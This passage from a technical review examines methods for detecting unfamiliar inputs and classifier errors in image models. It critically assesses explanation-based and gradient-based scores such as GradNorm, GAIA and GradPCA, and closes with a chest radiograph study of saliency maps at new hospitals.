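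With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the decoder had an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.907 for softmax, 0.917 for energy and 0.923 for Mahalanobis distance. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 0.867, compared with 0.842 for ReAct, the best baseline. On Tiny ImageNet, the decoder and ReAct had similar AUROCs (0.853 and 0.855), but the decoder had a lower FPR95 (54.7% against 61.1%).

These are strong baselines, but the comparison favors the decoder, which trained on 10,000 unfamiliar images for the CIFAR tests and 20,000 for Tiny ImageNet, while the baselines had no such training. With fewer than 10,000, the decoder's AUROC fell considerably on one type of network. In the Tiny ImageNet test, the unfamiliar training images were photographs of places, and so was one of the test sets. A fairer baseline would be an ordinary classifier trained on the same features to separate the same familiar and unfamiliar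 images. Without it, we can't tell whether drawing a heat map helps.

The decoder's map estimates how an image differs from a similar training image, whereas an attribution map estimates which pixels led the classifier to its answer. When Hornauer and Belagiannis greatly increased the brightness of a photograph of a horse, the decoder's map highlighted most of the picture. They count this as correct behaviour, but an operator would probably consider it a false alarm if the classifier still recognised the horse.

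STOOD-X (Sevillano-García, Luengo and Herrera, 2025, *STOOD-X Methodology*) tests whether an image is unfamiliar before producing any explanation. It measures the distances from the image's features to those of its 500 nearest training images in the predicted class, and from those neighbours to their own nearest neighbours. A rank test then checks whether the image's distances are larger.

Suppose the test used only three distances from each group, with 5, 6 and 7 for the new image and 1, 2 and 3 for a neighbour. If both groups came from the same distribution, the new image would have the three largest values with probability 1 in 20, so the $p$-value is 0.05. Sevillano-García and colleagues misinterpret this number as the likelihood that the image is familiar. The test also assumes that the distances are independent, but distances that share the same images aren't. The number can still be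 a useful score for ranking images.

Sevillano-García and colleagues compared STOOD-X with 11 detectors, several of them based on confidence. On near-OOD images, with a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, STOOD-X had an AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.801 for relative Mahalanobis distance and 0.589 for softmax with an adjusted temperature. On ResNet-50, STOOD-X reached 0.777, below relative Mahalanobis distance at 0.806. The researchers chose what share of the features to use by its AUROC on the near-OOD benchmark itself, which favours their method. This choice made little difference on ImageNet but changed the CIFAR-10 result by up to 1.6 percentage points.

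The explanation shows the nearest training images and highlights the features they share with the input. In one example, the input was a picture of an angler holding a fish, and the highlighted features included the angler's head. In another, the network had classified a picture as a fox, and the explanation highlighted a stone. Examples like these can help a team find shortcuts in a network. But removing the explanation stage would not change any detection score, so the results are not evidence that attributions can detect unfamiliar inputs.

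### Comparing attributions across a batch

An operator who wants to detect a shift in a batch can compare many attributions at once. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) do this for tabular data, such as census records. They compute Shapley values for held-out familiar records and for a new batch, then train a second classifier to tell the two groups apart. An AUROC near 0.5 on records not used to train this classifier suggests that the attributions haven't changed, and a higher value suggests that they have. The second classifier is linear, so its coefficients show which features changed.

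A record's Shapley values add up to its prediction minus the average prediction. If the distribution of predictions changes, the distribution of attributions must therefore change too. The distribution of attributions can also change while the distribution of predictions stays the same, because changes in several attributions can cancel out.

Take the model $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$, where the two inputs are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. Suppose their means move from (0, 0) to (1, −1). The predictions have a mean of 0 and a variance of 2 both before and after, so a monitor that watches only predictions sees no change. For a linear model with coefficients $a_i$ and independent inputs with training means $\mu_i$, the Shapley values are

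$$\phi_i(x) = a_i(x_i - \mu_i)$$

Here the attributions are $x_1$ and $x_2$. Their averages move to 1 and −1, and the best linear classifier separates old attributions from new ones with an AUROC of 0.84.

But since the attributions in this example equal the inputs, a classifier trained on the raw inputs would do exactly as well. The attributions become more useful when some inputs don't affect the model. Suppose the records also contain a third independent input, $x_3$, which the model ignores. The best possible linear classifiers would have these AUROCs:

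| Change in the new batch | Predictions | Raw inputs | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of $x_1$ and $x_2$ move to 1 and −1 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Means of $x_1$ and $x_2$ both move to 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Mean of $x_3$ moves to 1 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

In the last row, a monitor of raw inputs raises an alarm about a change that can't affect any prediction. A monitor of attributions doesn't, because the Shapley value of an ignored input is always zero. This benefit of weighting by relevance is guaranteed only for inputs that the model ignores completely. If the coefficient of $x_3$ were 0.001, its attributions would be tiny but would still shift by one standard deviation. AUROC doesn't depend on scale, so the classifier could still detect a change that hardly affects predictions.

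Attributions can also reveal changes in the relationship between inputs. In one test, the target was the product of two inputs plus a little noise, and the correlation between the inputs rose from 0 to 0.2. Neither input's own distribution changed detectably ($p$-values of 0.33 and 0.60), but the distributions of the Shapley values did ($p$-values below $10^{-147}$). However, the predictions shifted too. For an ideal model of this product, each input's Shapley value is half the prediction, so the attributions add no information beyond the predictions.

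Attributions have an advantage when the model also depends on another feature. If the model is $x_1x_2 + x_3$, the same rise in correlation raises the average prediction by 0.2, and the predictions have a standard deviation of about 1.4. The combined attribution of $x_1$ and $x_2$ rises by the same amount, but its standard deviation is only about 1.0 because the variation in $x_3$ goes into a separate attribution. Mougan and colleagues tested a model of this form and found attributions more sensitive than predictions or raw inputs. Their baselines also included statistical tests on the model's outputs and an estimate of its uncertainty. They didn't test whether adding attributions to those monitors would improve detection, although a linear classifier that has all the attributions can recover the prediction by adding them up.

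To test their method on real data, Mougan and colleagues trained a model on 2014 census records from California to predict whether a person's commute took more than 20 minutes. They compared its attributions for the 2014 data with those for 2018 records from different places. California's AUROC was closest to the baseline for familiar data, and Puerto Rico's was the highest, with citizenship status contributing most to the difference there. This ordering is plausible, but it doesn't show that the model made more mistakes in Puerto Rico. The researchers say their method can't predict a loss of accuracy, and they leave open whether it would work for images or text.

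It also can't detect a change in the relationship between the inputs and the right answer. If a new railway line shortened everyone's commute but left the other census answers unchanged, the model's predictions and attributions would stay the same, and many of the predictions would be wrong.

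## What gradient-based detection scores measure

Most attribution maps are computed from gradients, and a detector can also compute its score directly from gradients without producing an explanation first. Some of these scores have very strong published results. How much they measure beyond the network's confidence depends partly on whether they use gradients with respect to its weights or its features.

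### Gradients of weights and gradients of features

The last layer shows the difference most clearly. Write $h$ for the network's final feature vector and $w_c$ for the weights of class $c$. Apart from a constant, the logit is $S_c = w_c \cdot h$, and its gradients are

$$\nabla_{w_c} S_c = h, \qquad \nabla_h S_c = w_c$$

At the last layer, the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to the weights equals the image's features. The gradient with respect to the features equals the class's weights, so it is the same for every image with that predicted class. Suppose the class has weights (2, −1) and an image has features (3, 4). The weight gradient is (3, 4), and the feature gradient is (2, −1). For another image with the same predicted class but features (1, 5), the weight gradient is (1, 5), while the feature gradient is still (2, −1). Feature gradients can reveal more about an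 individual image only at earlier layers.

GradNorm, the best-known gradient-based detector, uses gradients with respect to weights, as training does. Attribution maps use gradients with respect to pixels or features, so GradNorm isn't based on an explanation.

GradNorm measures the size of the gradient with respect to the network's weights, which is normally larger for familiar inputs. Papers often describe it imprecisely. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines it as the size of the gradient with respect to the input, in a passage about how OOD inputs often have larger gradients. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) groups it with scores based on the logits, which is closer but leaves out the features. ODIN and two recent successors, IODIN and AdaScale, do use input gradients, but only to alter the input before scoring it.

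### How GradNorm factorises

Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, proposed GradNorm. It starts from the loss that would train the network to give all $K$ classes the same probability:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_c \log p_c(x)$$

The derivative of this loss with respect to the logit of class $c$ is $p_c - 1/K$. The weight that connects feature $i$ to class $c$ affects only that logit, in proportion to $h_i$, so its derivative is $h_i(p_c - 1/K)$. GradNorm adds up the absolute values of these derivatives over all the last-layer weights:

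$$s_{\text{GradNorm}}(x) = \sum_i\sum_c |h_i|\,\Big|p_c - \frac{1}{K}\Big| = \lVert h\rVert_1 \sum_c \Big|p_c - \frac{1}{K}\Big|$$

The score is the size of the final features times the summed distance of the class probabilities from uniform. Both factors come from a forward pass, so computing the score doesn't require a gradient.

Suppose there are three classes. One input has features of size 10 and probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Their distances from 1/3 add up to 1.13, and multiplying by the feature size gives a score of 11.3. Another input has features of size 6 and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the distances add up to 0.33 and the score is 2.0. The first input looks more familiar both because its features are larger and because the network is more confident.

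On a ResNet trained on ImageNet, GradNorm had an average FPR95 of 54.7% over four OOD datasets, better than energy (71.0%) and softmax (77.0%). On a DenseNet it reached 41.0%, compared with 51.3% for energy. Huang and colleagues also tested GradNorm's two factors separately on the ResNet. Feature size alone had an AUROC of 0.747 and the output factor alone had 0.817, while their product had 0.863, so feature size evidently adds information that the output factor lacks.

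Huang and colleagues conclude that the gradient space is better for detection than the output space, partly because GradNorm outperforms the loss used directly as a score. But the loss depends only on the class probabilities, while GradNorm also depends on the size of the features, so this comparison doesn't show that taking a gradient helps.

Like energy, the output factor is a poor way to catch wrong answers on familiar inputs. With eight diagnoses, it is 1.75 when the network assigns all the probability to melanoma and 1.5 when it splits the probability evenly between melanoma and an ordinary mole. The highest class probability drops much more, from 1 to 0.5.

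### Whether the gradient is necessary

*How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) tested the output factor against GradNorm and six other gradient-based scores. Each network was trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) or CIFAR-10, and tested with the other two datasets as OOD, which gave six pairings. The output factor alone had an average AUROC of 0.935, compared with 0.906 for GradNorm on the last layer and 0.892 for GradNorm on all the weights.

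Multiplying by the size of the features helped in only one of the six pairings, raising the AUROC from 0.948 to 0.995 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the OOD data. When house numbers were the familiar data and handwritten digits were the OOD data, the AUROC fell from 0.811 to 0.735.

On ImageNet, with the same kind of ResNet and the same four OOD datasets as Huang and colleagues, feature size mattered more. The average AUROCs were:

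| Output score | Alone | Times the size of the features |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.792 | 0.821 |
| Distance from uniform | 0.816 | 0.864 (GradNorm) |
| Energy | 0.827 | 0.879 |

The product of energy and feature size beat GradNorm on all four datasets. Igoe and colleagues raised the product's AUROC to 0.917 by changing the exponent in the measure of feature size from 1 to 0.3. They acknowledge that this isn't a fair result, because they chose the exponent using the test data.

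One of the other scores they tested was their own ExGrad, which computes the size of the gradient for each possible label and averages these sizes using the predicted probabilities. On the last layer it equals

$$2\,\lVert h\rVert_1\sum_c p_c(1-p_c)$$

The sum is small when the network is confident, so a high score should mean an unfamiliar input. But on ImageNet, familiar inputs tend to have larger features, which raises their scores. In the three-class example, the first input scores 3.7 and the second scores 7.4, as intended. If the first input's features were size 30 instead of 10, it would score 11.1 and look less familiar than the second. This conflict may be why ExGrad had an AUROC of only 0.694 on ImageNet, although it reached 0.925 on the small pairings. Igoe and colleagues say the cause is unclear, and they found that a version with the sum reversed also did worse when multiplied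 by feature size.

### Whether gradients show how much a network must learn

A different reason to expect weight gradients to reveal unfamiliar inputs comes from their role in training, where a large gradient means that the weights need to change a lot. Lee, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis*, argue that an unfamiliar input should require large changes because the network hasn't learned the features to represent it. In their example, a network trained on the digits 0 and 6 has learned features for curves but not straight lines, so it can only approximate a 1. If the network had also been trained on the digit 7, it would already have a suitable feature.

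At test time nobody knows the right label, so Lee and colleagues compute gradients for an artificial label that combines several classes. They report that this improves AUROC over earlier methods by up to 2.7% for OOD inputs, 19.8% for adversarial inputs and 35.6% for corrupted inputs.

By this reasoning, unfamiliar inputs should produce larger gradients, the opposite of the pattern GradNorm relies on, even though an earlier method from the same group used essentially the same loss. That method trained a second classifier on the gradients of ID and OOD examples, so it could learn whether larger or smaller gradients indicated an OOD input.

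Igoe and colleagues dispute the explanation that gradients work because the network is missing features. The easiest way to fit one image to an artificial label is to change the network's output for that image, which doesn't require learning anything general. They therefore designed a score whose loss also includes one correctly labelled training image per class, so that damaging the network's existing knowledge would raise the loss. They argue that if the explanation were right, gradients from the whole network should detect out-of-distribution inputs better than gradients from the last layer. The average AUROC was 0.787 for the whole network and 0.925 for the last layer.

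This is good evidence that these particular scores don't detect missing features, but it doesn't show that the earlier layers' gradients contain no useful information. Adding up the absolute values of millions of derivatives could hide a pattern that a better summary would reveal. The whole-network result also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.224 over the six pairings.

The factorisation is exact only for the weight gradients of the last layer, so it doesn't directly apply to scores that use feature gradients from earlier layers. Igoe and colleagues allow that gradients may contain useful information. They claim only that the information used by the methods they examined could be obtained more easily.

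### GAIA-Z: counting non-zero gradients

*GAIA* uses feature gradients, the kind behind attribution maps. Each of its two detectors computes a number for every channel of the network's inner layers and combines these numbers into a score. A high score means the input is unfamiliar.

GAIA-Z takes the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to every activation. If channel $k$ is a grid of $W \times H$ activations $A^k_{ij}$, its number is the share of positions where the gradient isn't zero:

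$$z_k = \frac{1}{WH}\,\Big|\Big\{(i,j) : \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \ne 0\Big\}\Big|$$

The score is the square root of the sum of $z_k^2$ over all channels and layers used. Each $z_k$ is the share of positions in a channel where the gradient is non-zero, whatever its size. Suppose there are two channels with four positions each. If a familiar image has a non-zero gradient at one position in the first channel and none in the second, the shares are 0.25 and 0, and the score is 0.25. If an unfamiliar image has non-zero gradients at three positions in each channel, both shares are 0.75 and the score is 1.06.

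The idea came from observing that OOD images produced far fewer zero gradients than familiar ones in a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. *GAIA* links this to the rule that a good explanation should give zero attribution to a feature with no effect on the output. The paper proves that a feature whose gradient is always zero gets zero attribution. It doesn't prove that OOD inputs should have fewer such features, so the support for the score is experimental.

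In a ReLU network, an activation typically has a gradient of exactly zero when every path from it to the logit passes through an inactive ReLU. The count therefore partly reflects how many later units are active, which a detector could measure without gradients. A useful control would compare GAIA-Z with a direct count of active units, but the paper's baselines don't include such a count.

### GAIA-A: averaging gradients over channels

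GAIA-A starts from the channel weights in Grad-CAM, which are average gradients. On the small ResNet, these averages had more extreme values for OOD images. The final version of the score has two parts. The inner term for channel $k$ measures how strongly the channel affects $\Phi$, the sum of the activations in the last feature map:

$$I_k = \Big|\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big|$$

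The output term $O$ is the average size of the gradient of $\sum_c \log p_c$ with respect to the last feature map. GAIA-A divides each inner term by $\sqrt{O}$ and combines the results as GAIA-Z does. Since $O$ is the same for every channel, it can come outside the sum:

$$s_{\text{GAIA-A}}(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{O}}\sqrt{\sum_k I_k^2}$$

GAIA-A is therefore also a combination of one factor from inside the network and one from its output.

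### What GAIA achieved

The table shows the average FPR95 that *GAIA* reports for each network. WRN40 is another convolutional network, and the ImageNet network is the ResNet that Huang and colleagues used.

| Familiar data and network | Softmax | Best earlier method | GAIA-Z | GAIA-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 50.6% | 26.4% (ASH) | 3.3% | 12.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN40 | 46.3% | 37.1% (ODIN) | 18.0% | 18.8% |
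| CIFAR-100, ResNet34 | 82.8% | 74.5% (ReAct) | 29.1% | 69.0% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN40 | 81.3% | 66.1% (nearest neighbours) | 38.6% | 36.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 77.0% | 32.2% (ASH) | 52.9% | 37.4% |

The improvements on CIFAR are large, and training the ResNet34 with five random seeds changed GAIA-Z's results by only a few percentage points. On ImageNet, neither detector beat ASH on average, though *GAIA* notes that ASH needs careful tuning. GAIA-Z did have an FPR95 of only 11.3% on textures.

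The CIFAR averages also obscure GAIA-Z's worst results, which were on cropped Tiny ImageNet photographs of everyday objects, much like those in CIFAR. On WRN40 with CIFAR-100, it accepted 87.1% of these photographs as in-distribution, compared with 76.9% for softmax. The other OOD datasets contained house numbers, scenes and textures. There was no standard near-OOD test, such as CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, which would have been more relevant to a clinic worried about eczema.

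*GAIA* reports poorer performance on transformers, without giving figures, and explains it by the difficulty of applying attribution methods to them. GAIA-Z may also perform worse because many transformers use smooth activation functions, which rarely produce a gradient of exactly zero. Nearly every share would then be close to 1 for both familiar and unfamiliar images.

Neither detector takes much extra time. According to the supplement to *GAIA*, GAIA-A took 54 milliseconds per ImageNet image in batches of eight and GAIA-Z took 87, compared with 49 for softmax.

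### What the ablation shows

*GAIA* also tested simpler versions of GAIA-A on ImageNet. The averages over the four OOD datasets were:

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, for comparison | 0.793 | 77.0% |
| GAIA-A, predicted class only | 0.781 | 71.0% |
| Output term only | 0.845 | 67.0% |
| Inner term only | 0.846 | 56.7% |
| Full GAIA-A | 0.919 | 37.4% |

The version restricted to the predicted class is the closest to an explanation, because it uses the same channel averages as a Grad-CAM map. Averaged across datasets, it did slightly worse than softmax on AUROC and somewhat better on FPR95, but results varied widely between datasets. Its AUROC on textures was 0.896, compared with 0.745 for softmax, but on iNaturalist's plants it was 0.740, compared with softmax's 0.876. Since the two scores fail on different images, a combination might beat both, but *GAIA* doesn't report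 one.

Most of the full score's advantage comes from changes that move it away from explaining the prediction. The output term turns out to be a measure of confidence. With a linear last layer, the gradient of $\sum_c \log p_c$ with respect to the final features is

$$\nabla_h \sum_c \log p_c = \sum_c w_c - K\sum_c p_c w_c$$

The weights are the same for every input, so the input affects this gradient only through the class probabilities. Average pooling divides the gradient by the number of positions in the feature map, which is also the same for every input of a given size. The gradient is zero when the probabilities are uniform, because the two sums cancel, and it normally grows as the network becomes more confident. According to the supplement, the output term has a similar effect to the output factor in GradNorm.

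Suppose three classes have the weights (3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 0), which add up to (3, 3). With probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the gradient is (3, 3) − 3 × (2.7, 0.15) = (−5.1, 2.55), and its absolute values add up to 7.65. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the gradient is (−1.5, 0.3), and its absolute values add up to 1.8. GAIA-A divides by the square root of this sum, so the less confident input would score about twice as high if the inner terms were equal.

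The inner term doesn't refer to any class. If the final activations are all zero or positive, as they are after a ReLU, then $\Phi$ is proportional to $\lVert h\rVert_1$, the same feature size that GradNorm uses. The inner term measures how sensitive that size is to earlier activations. Combining it with the output term raised the AUROC from about 0.85 to 0.919, which is evidence that information from inside the network can improve on a confidence score alone. However, neither term explains why the network chose its answer.

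This gain may not require gradients. Igoe and colleagues' best product of feature size and energy had an AUROC of 0.917 on the same benchmark, about the same as GAIA-A, without computing any gradients. They chose their exponent on the test data, but GAIA-A's design has similar choices. Dividing by $O$ instead of $\sqrt{O}$ raised its FPR95 from 37.4% to 48.2%, and using all layers instead of only the last block raised it to 42.4%. *GAIA* calls the method free of hyperparameters, but it reports these comparisons on the same four OOD datasets as the main results. Its best choice of layers also differs between CIFAR and ImageNet.

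### Whether the CIFAR gains held

*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) tested GAIA on two publicly available CIFAR-100 networks with similar accuracy. On one, a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100 from scratch, GAIA-Z had an AUROC of 0.973 on house numbers, against 0.834 for softmax. *GAIA* reported a similar figure, 0.971, for the same architecture and OOD data.

The other network was a ResNetV2-50 that its developers had trained on a large general image collection and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The AUROCs were very different:

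| OOD images | Softmax | GAIA-Z | GAIA-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.859 | 0.818 | 0.891 |
| Places | 0.812 | 0.464 | 0.797 |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 0.829 | 0.786 | 0.840 |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 0.800 | 0.377 | 0.765 |
| iSUN scenes | 0.795 | 0.467 | 0.736 |
| Textures | 0.834 | 0.926 | 0.851 |
| Average | 0.821 | 0.640 | 0.813 |

GAIA-Z was worse than chance on three of the six datasets. On Places, *GAIA* had reported an AUROC of 0.972 with its own ResNet34. GAIA-A did better than GAIA-Z but was slightly worse than softmax on average. The gains on CIFAR therefore held on one dataset with a network much like the original, but disappeared with a fine-tuned network.

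More broadly, Seleznova and colleagues found that detectors that look for abnormal behaviour, including GAIA, ODIN and energy, tended to do relatively better on networks trained from scratch, while those that measure departure from the structure of the training data, such as nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis distance, tended to do better on pretrained ones. The researchers suggest that the general-purpose features of pretrained networks suppress the irregularities that the first group depends on. The two CIFAR-100 networks also differ in depth and design, so pretraining may not fully explain the difference. Still, a skin clinic is much more likely to fine-tune a pretrained network than to train one from scratch, so the less favourable result, from the pretrained network, is more relevant.

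### Later gradient-based detectors

Seleznova and colleagues' detector, GradPCA, uses the direction of weight gradients instead of their size. It computes the average gradient for each class on the training data and finds the main directions in which these averages vary. For a new input, it subtracts the overall average gradient and measures what fraction of the remaining gradient's length lies in those directions. If the main directions are the first two of three coordinates, a remaining gradient of (3, 4, 0) scores 1, while (3, 0, 4) scores 3/5 = 0.6, suggesting a less familiar input.

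The method relies on the finding that, in well-trained networks, images of the same class produce similar gradients, while images of different classes produce nearly unrelated ones. If all in-distribution gradients lay exactly in a small set of directions, any gradient with a component outside that set would have to come from an OOD input. However, an OOD input can also produce a gradient inside the set.

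GradPCA had the best average AUROC over six benchmarks on CIFAR and ImageNet. On the fine-tuned CIFAR-100 network it reached 0.940, far above GAIA, but the best result on that network, 0.954, came from a method that applies a similar analysis to features instead of gradients.

*Gradient Short-Circuit* (Gu, Qiao and Li, 2025) uses feature gradients to find the 5% of features to which the predicted class's logit is most sensitive, sets them to zero, and computes the energy from the new logits. The reasoning is much like ReAct's, but Gu and colleagues add that the gradients around OOD images are disorganised.

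By default, the method works on the features that feed the last layer. If that layer is linear, as in ResNet-50, the gradient is $w_c$, the weight vector for the predicted class, so the method removes the same features from every image with that predicted class. An operator could store a list of these features for each class instead of computing gradients. The gradients at that layer can't be more disorganised for one image than for another with the same predicted class, so any benefit must come from which features are removed.

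Gu and colleagues report an FPR95 of 7.9% on CIFAR-10 and 23.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 13.9% and 28.3% for the best earlier method they tested. They also report modest improvements on two ImageNet transformers, but compare their method with only one other there. Their main comparisons don't include GAIA or GradNorm. The ImageNet results also need checking, because several baselines, including softmax, energy, ReAct and nearest neighbours, have the same figures on MobileNetV2 as on ResNet-50. Two different networks are unlikely to produce results that match to the second decimal place on every dataset.

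Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, argue that any detector relying on a single signal, including a gradient, is fragile because an adversarial change can preserve the signal while altering the classifier's decision. Their detector combines energy with measures of how easily the prediction changes near a decision boundary and whether it stays the same when the image is transformed. On four ImageNet-scale networks, it had the best average AUROC of the 16 detectors compared under adversarial changes, and it was competitive on ordinary OOD images. The attacks weren't designed to defeat TriScore, so an attacker who knew about all three signals might do better.

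## Testing whether explanations add anything to confidence

An explanation score can do well in a test simply because it tracks the model's confidence. GAIA-A's ablation partly checked for this by comparing the full score with its confidence term alone. However, Igoe and colleagues reached a similar AUROC without computing any gradients. A team that already records confidence needs to know how much adding the explanation score improves its detector.

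### How to run the comparison

The team first has to choose whether to detect wrong answers or unfamiliar inputs, because an explanation score might help with only one of these. It then uses the strongest confidence scores it has for that target as a baseline, since almost any extra score looks useful next to a weak baseline.

Next, the team fits two detectors to the same labelled examples. Suppose it has two confidence scores, $m$ and $g$, and an explanation score $e$. With logistic regression, the detectors are

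$$s_0 = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_1 m + \beta_2 g), \qquad s_1 = \sigma(\gamma_0 + \gamma_1 m + \gamma_2 g + \gamma_3 e)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The added value is the AUROC of $s_1$ minus the AUROC of $s_0$, measured on examples that neither detector has seen. If some patients have several images, all the images of one patient should go on the same side of the split.

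The difference in AUROC needs a margin of error. To estimate it, the team can draw many random samples from the test set, with replacement, and compute both detectors' AUROCs on each sample. Using the same images for both detectors each time shows how much the difference between them varies.

Finally, the team repeats the comparison at a new site without refitting anything. This result matters most to a hospital adopting a detector, because hospitals usually start using one before anyone there has labelled images for it.

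An explanation score that beats chance still adds nothing if it ranks every input in the same order as confidence. A score that does no better than chance alone can still help when combined with confidence. Suppose confidence is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus 2 if the image is bright. On one dim and one bright image each, right answers score 1 and 3, and wrong answers score 0 and 2. Confidence ranks three of the four right-wrong pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. An explanation score that is 2 for bright images and 0 for dim ones has an AUROC of 0.5, but subtracting it from confidence raises the AUROC to 1.

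### What a class activation map can add

For one common kind of map, it's possible to work out in advance which part of it could be new. Many image classifiers end in global average pooling and a linear layer. If $w_{ck}$ is the weight of channel $k$ for class $c$ and $b_c$ is the bias, a constant that the layer adds, the logit is

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{ck}\,\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

The class activation map applies the same weights at each position, before any averaging:

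$$M_{ij} = \sum_k w_{ck} A^k_{ij}$$

Averaging the map over all positions and changing the order of the sums gives

$$\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{i,j} M_{ij} = S_c - b_c$$

The map's average is therefore the logit minus a constant. In these networks, Grad-CAM on the last feature map gives the same map, scaled by a constant and with negative values set to zero, because the gradient of the logit is $w_{ck}/WH$ at every position of channel $k$. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, conclude that such a map spatially rearranges the evidence in the class score and is not an independent measurement of the decision.

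The four-cell maps (8, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have an average of 2, so with the same bias their inputs have the same logit. The maps add only the layout of the evidence to what the logit provides, so a warning based on their average strength would distinguish the inputs no better than the logit does.

Grad-CAM's removal of negative values complicates this slightly. The maps (8, 0, 0, 0) and (10, −2, 0, 0) also have the same average, but their positive parts add up to 8 and 10. The total strength of a Grad-CAM map can therefore differ between inputs with the same logit, depending on how much negative evidence Grad-CAM removes. Integrated Gradients and SHAP keep negative values, and their attributions add up to the model's output minus a reference value, so their totals are redundant with that output.

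To measure layout, Chapagai and colleagues use what they call anatomical enrichment. It is the share of the attribution that falls in a region $R$, divided by that region's share of the image:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in R} M_{ij} \,\big/\, \sum_{i,j} M_{ij}}{|R| \,/\, WH}$$

The formula uses only positive attributions. If $R$ is the first cell, it covers a quarter of the image. The map (8, 0, 0, 0) has all its attribution there, so its enrichment is 1/0.25 = 4. The map (2, 2, 2, 2) has a quarter of its attribution there, so its enrichment is 0.25/0.25 = 1. Multiplying a map by a constant doesn't change its enrichment, so the part that duplicates the logit doesn't affect this measure. Dividing by the region's size also adjusts for differences in how tightly hospitals frame the chest.

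### A test on chest radiographs

Chapagai and colleagues trained two classifiers, a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), on chest radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested both on radiographs from other NIH patients, Stanford Hospital, and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each radiograph, the classifier decided separately whether each of up to 12 findings was present, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Each classifier made 303,768 decisions on 25,554 radiographs.

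The classifiers needed a warning system because between 47% and 66% of the findings they reported were wrong, depending on the model and the site.

The baseline combined two confidence scores, the margin (the distance between the model's output and its decision threshold) and the difference between the model's probabilities for a radiograph and its mirror image. The explanation score was the enrichment of the chest region, which the researchers outlined automatically around the lungs and heart. They fitted the detectors on half of the NIH test patients, then tested them on the other half and at the other sites.

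They specified three hypotheses before the analysis: maps for the same finding would be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital, wrong positive answers would have less concentrated maps than right ones, and adding enrichment to confidence would improve error detection at new hospitals.

The first hypothesis held for the convolutional network once the researchers looked at each finding separately. Its Grad-CAM maps were less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Vietnam, and more concentrated for none. The transformer's maps became more concentrated for some findings and less for others. A monitor that checks whole batches could use such changes to detect a new hospital, but they are a poor guide to accuracy. In Vietnam, both classifiers separated patients with and without a finding better than at the NIH. The convolutional network's average AUROC rose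 from 0.829 to 0.893, perhaps because the Vietnamese labels were cleaner.

The table gives the results for the other two hypotheses. The AUROCs compare right positive answers with wrong ones.

| Model and site | Margin alone | Enrichment alone | Both confidence scores | With enrichment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 | −0.009 |
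| DenseNet-121, Vietnam | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 | −0.023 |
| ViT-B/16, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.000 |
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 | +0.005 |
| ViT-B/16, Vietnam | 0.681 | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 | +0.002 |

Enrichment alone was close to chance except for DenseNet-121 in Vietnam, where it made the combined detector worse. The 95% interval for that fall runs from 0.016 to 0.032, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. All six intervals lie below a gain of 0.011, which would mean about one more correctly ranked pair in every hundred. They therefore rule out gains big enough to matter, which the lack of a significant gain would not do by itself.

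The mirror-image score had a similar problem in Vietnam. For DenseNet-121, the margin alone had an AUROC of 0.685 there, higher than the 0.669 of the two confidence scores together. The detector with enrichment was 0.039 worse than the best single confidence score.

The margin predicted errors only modestly, but better than the maps did. In Vietnam, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's positive answers were wrong. Keeping the half with the largest margins lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting by enrichment raised the error rate from 63.6% to 64.8%.

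### Why enrichment made the detector worse

At the NIH, among positive answers with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong. The fitted detector therefore gave enrichment a small negative weight (−0.071, after scaling the scores to a common spread). In Vietnam, answers with more concentrated maps were more likely to be right, so the weight from the NIH moved the ranking in the wrong direction. LIME and SHAP showed the same change between the two sites for this network, so the change can't be due to Grad-CAM alone.

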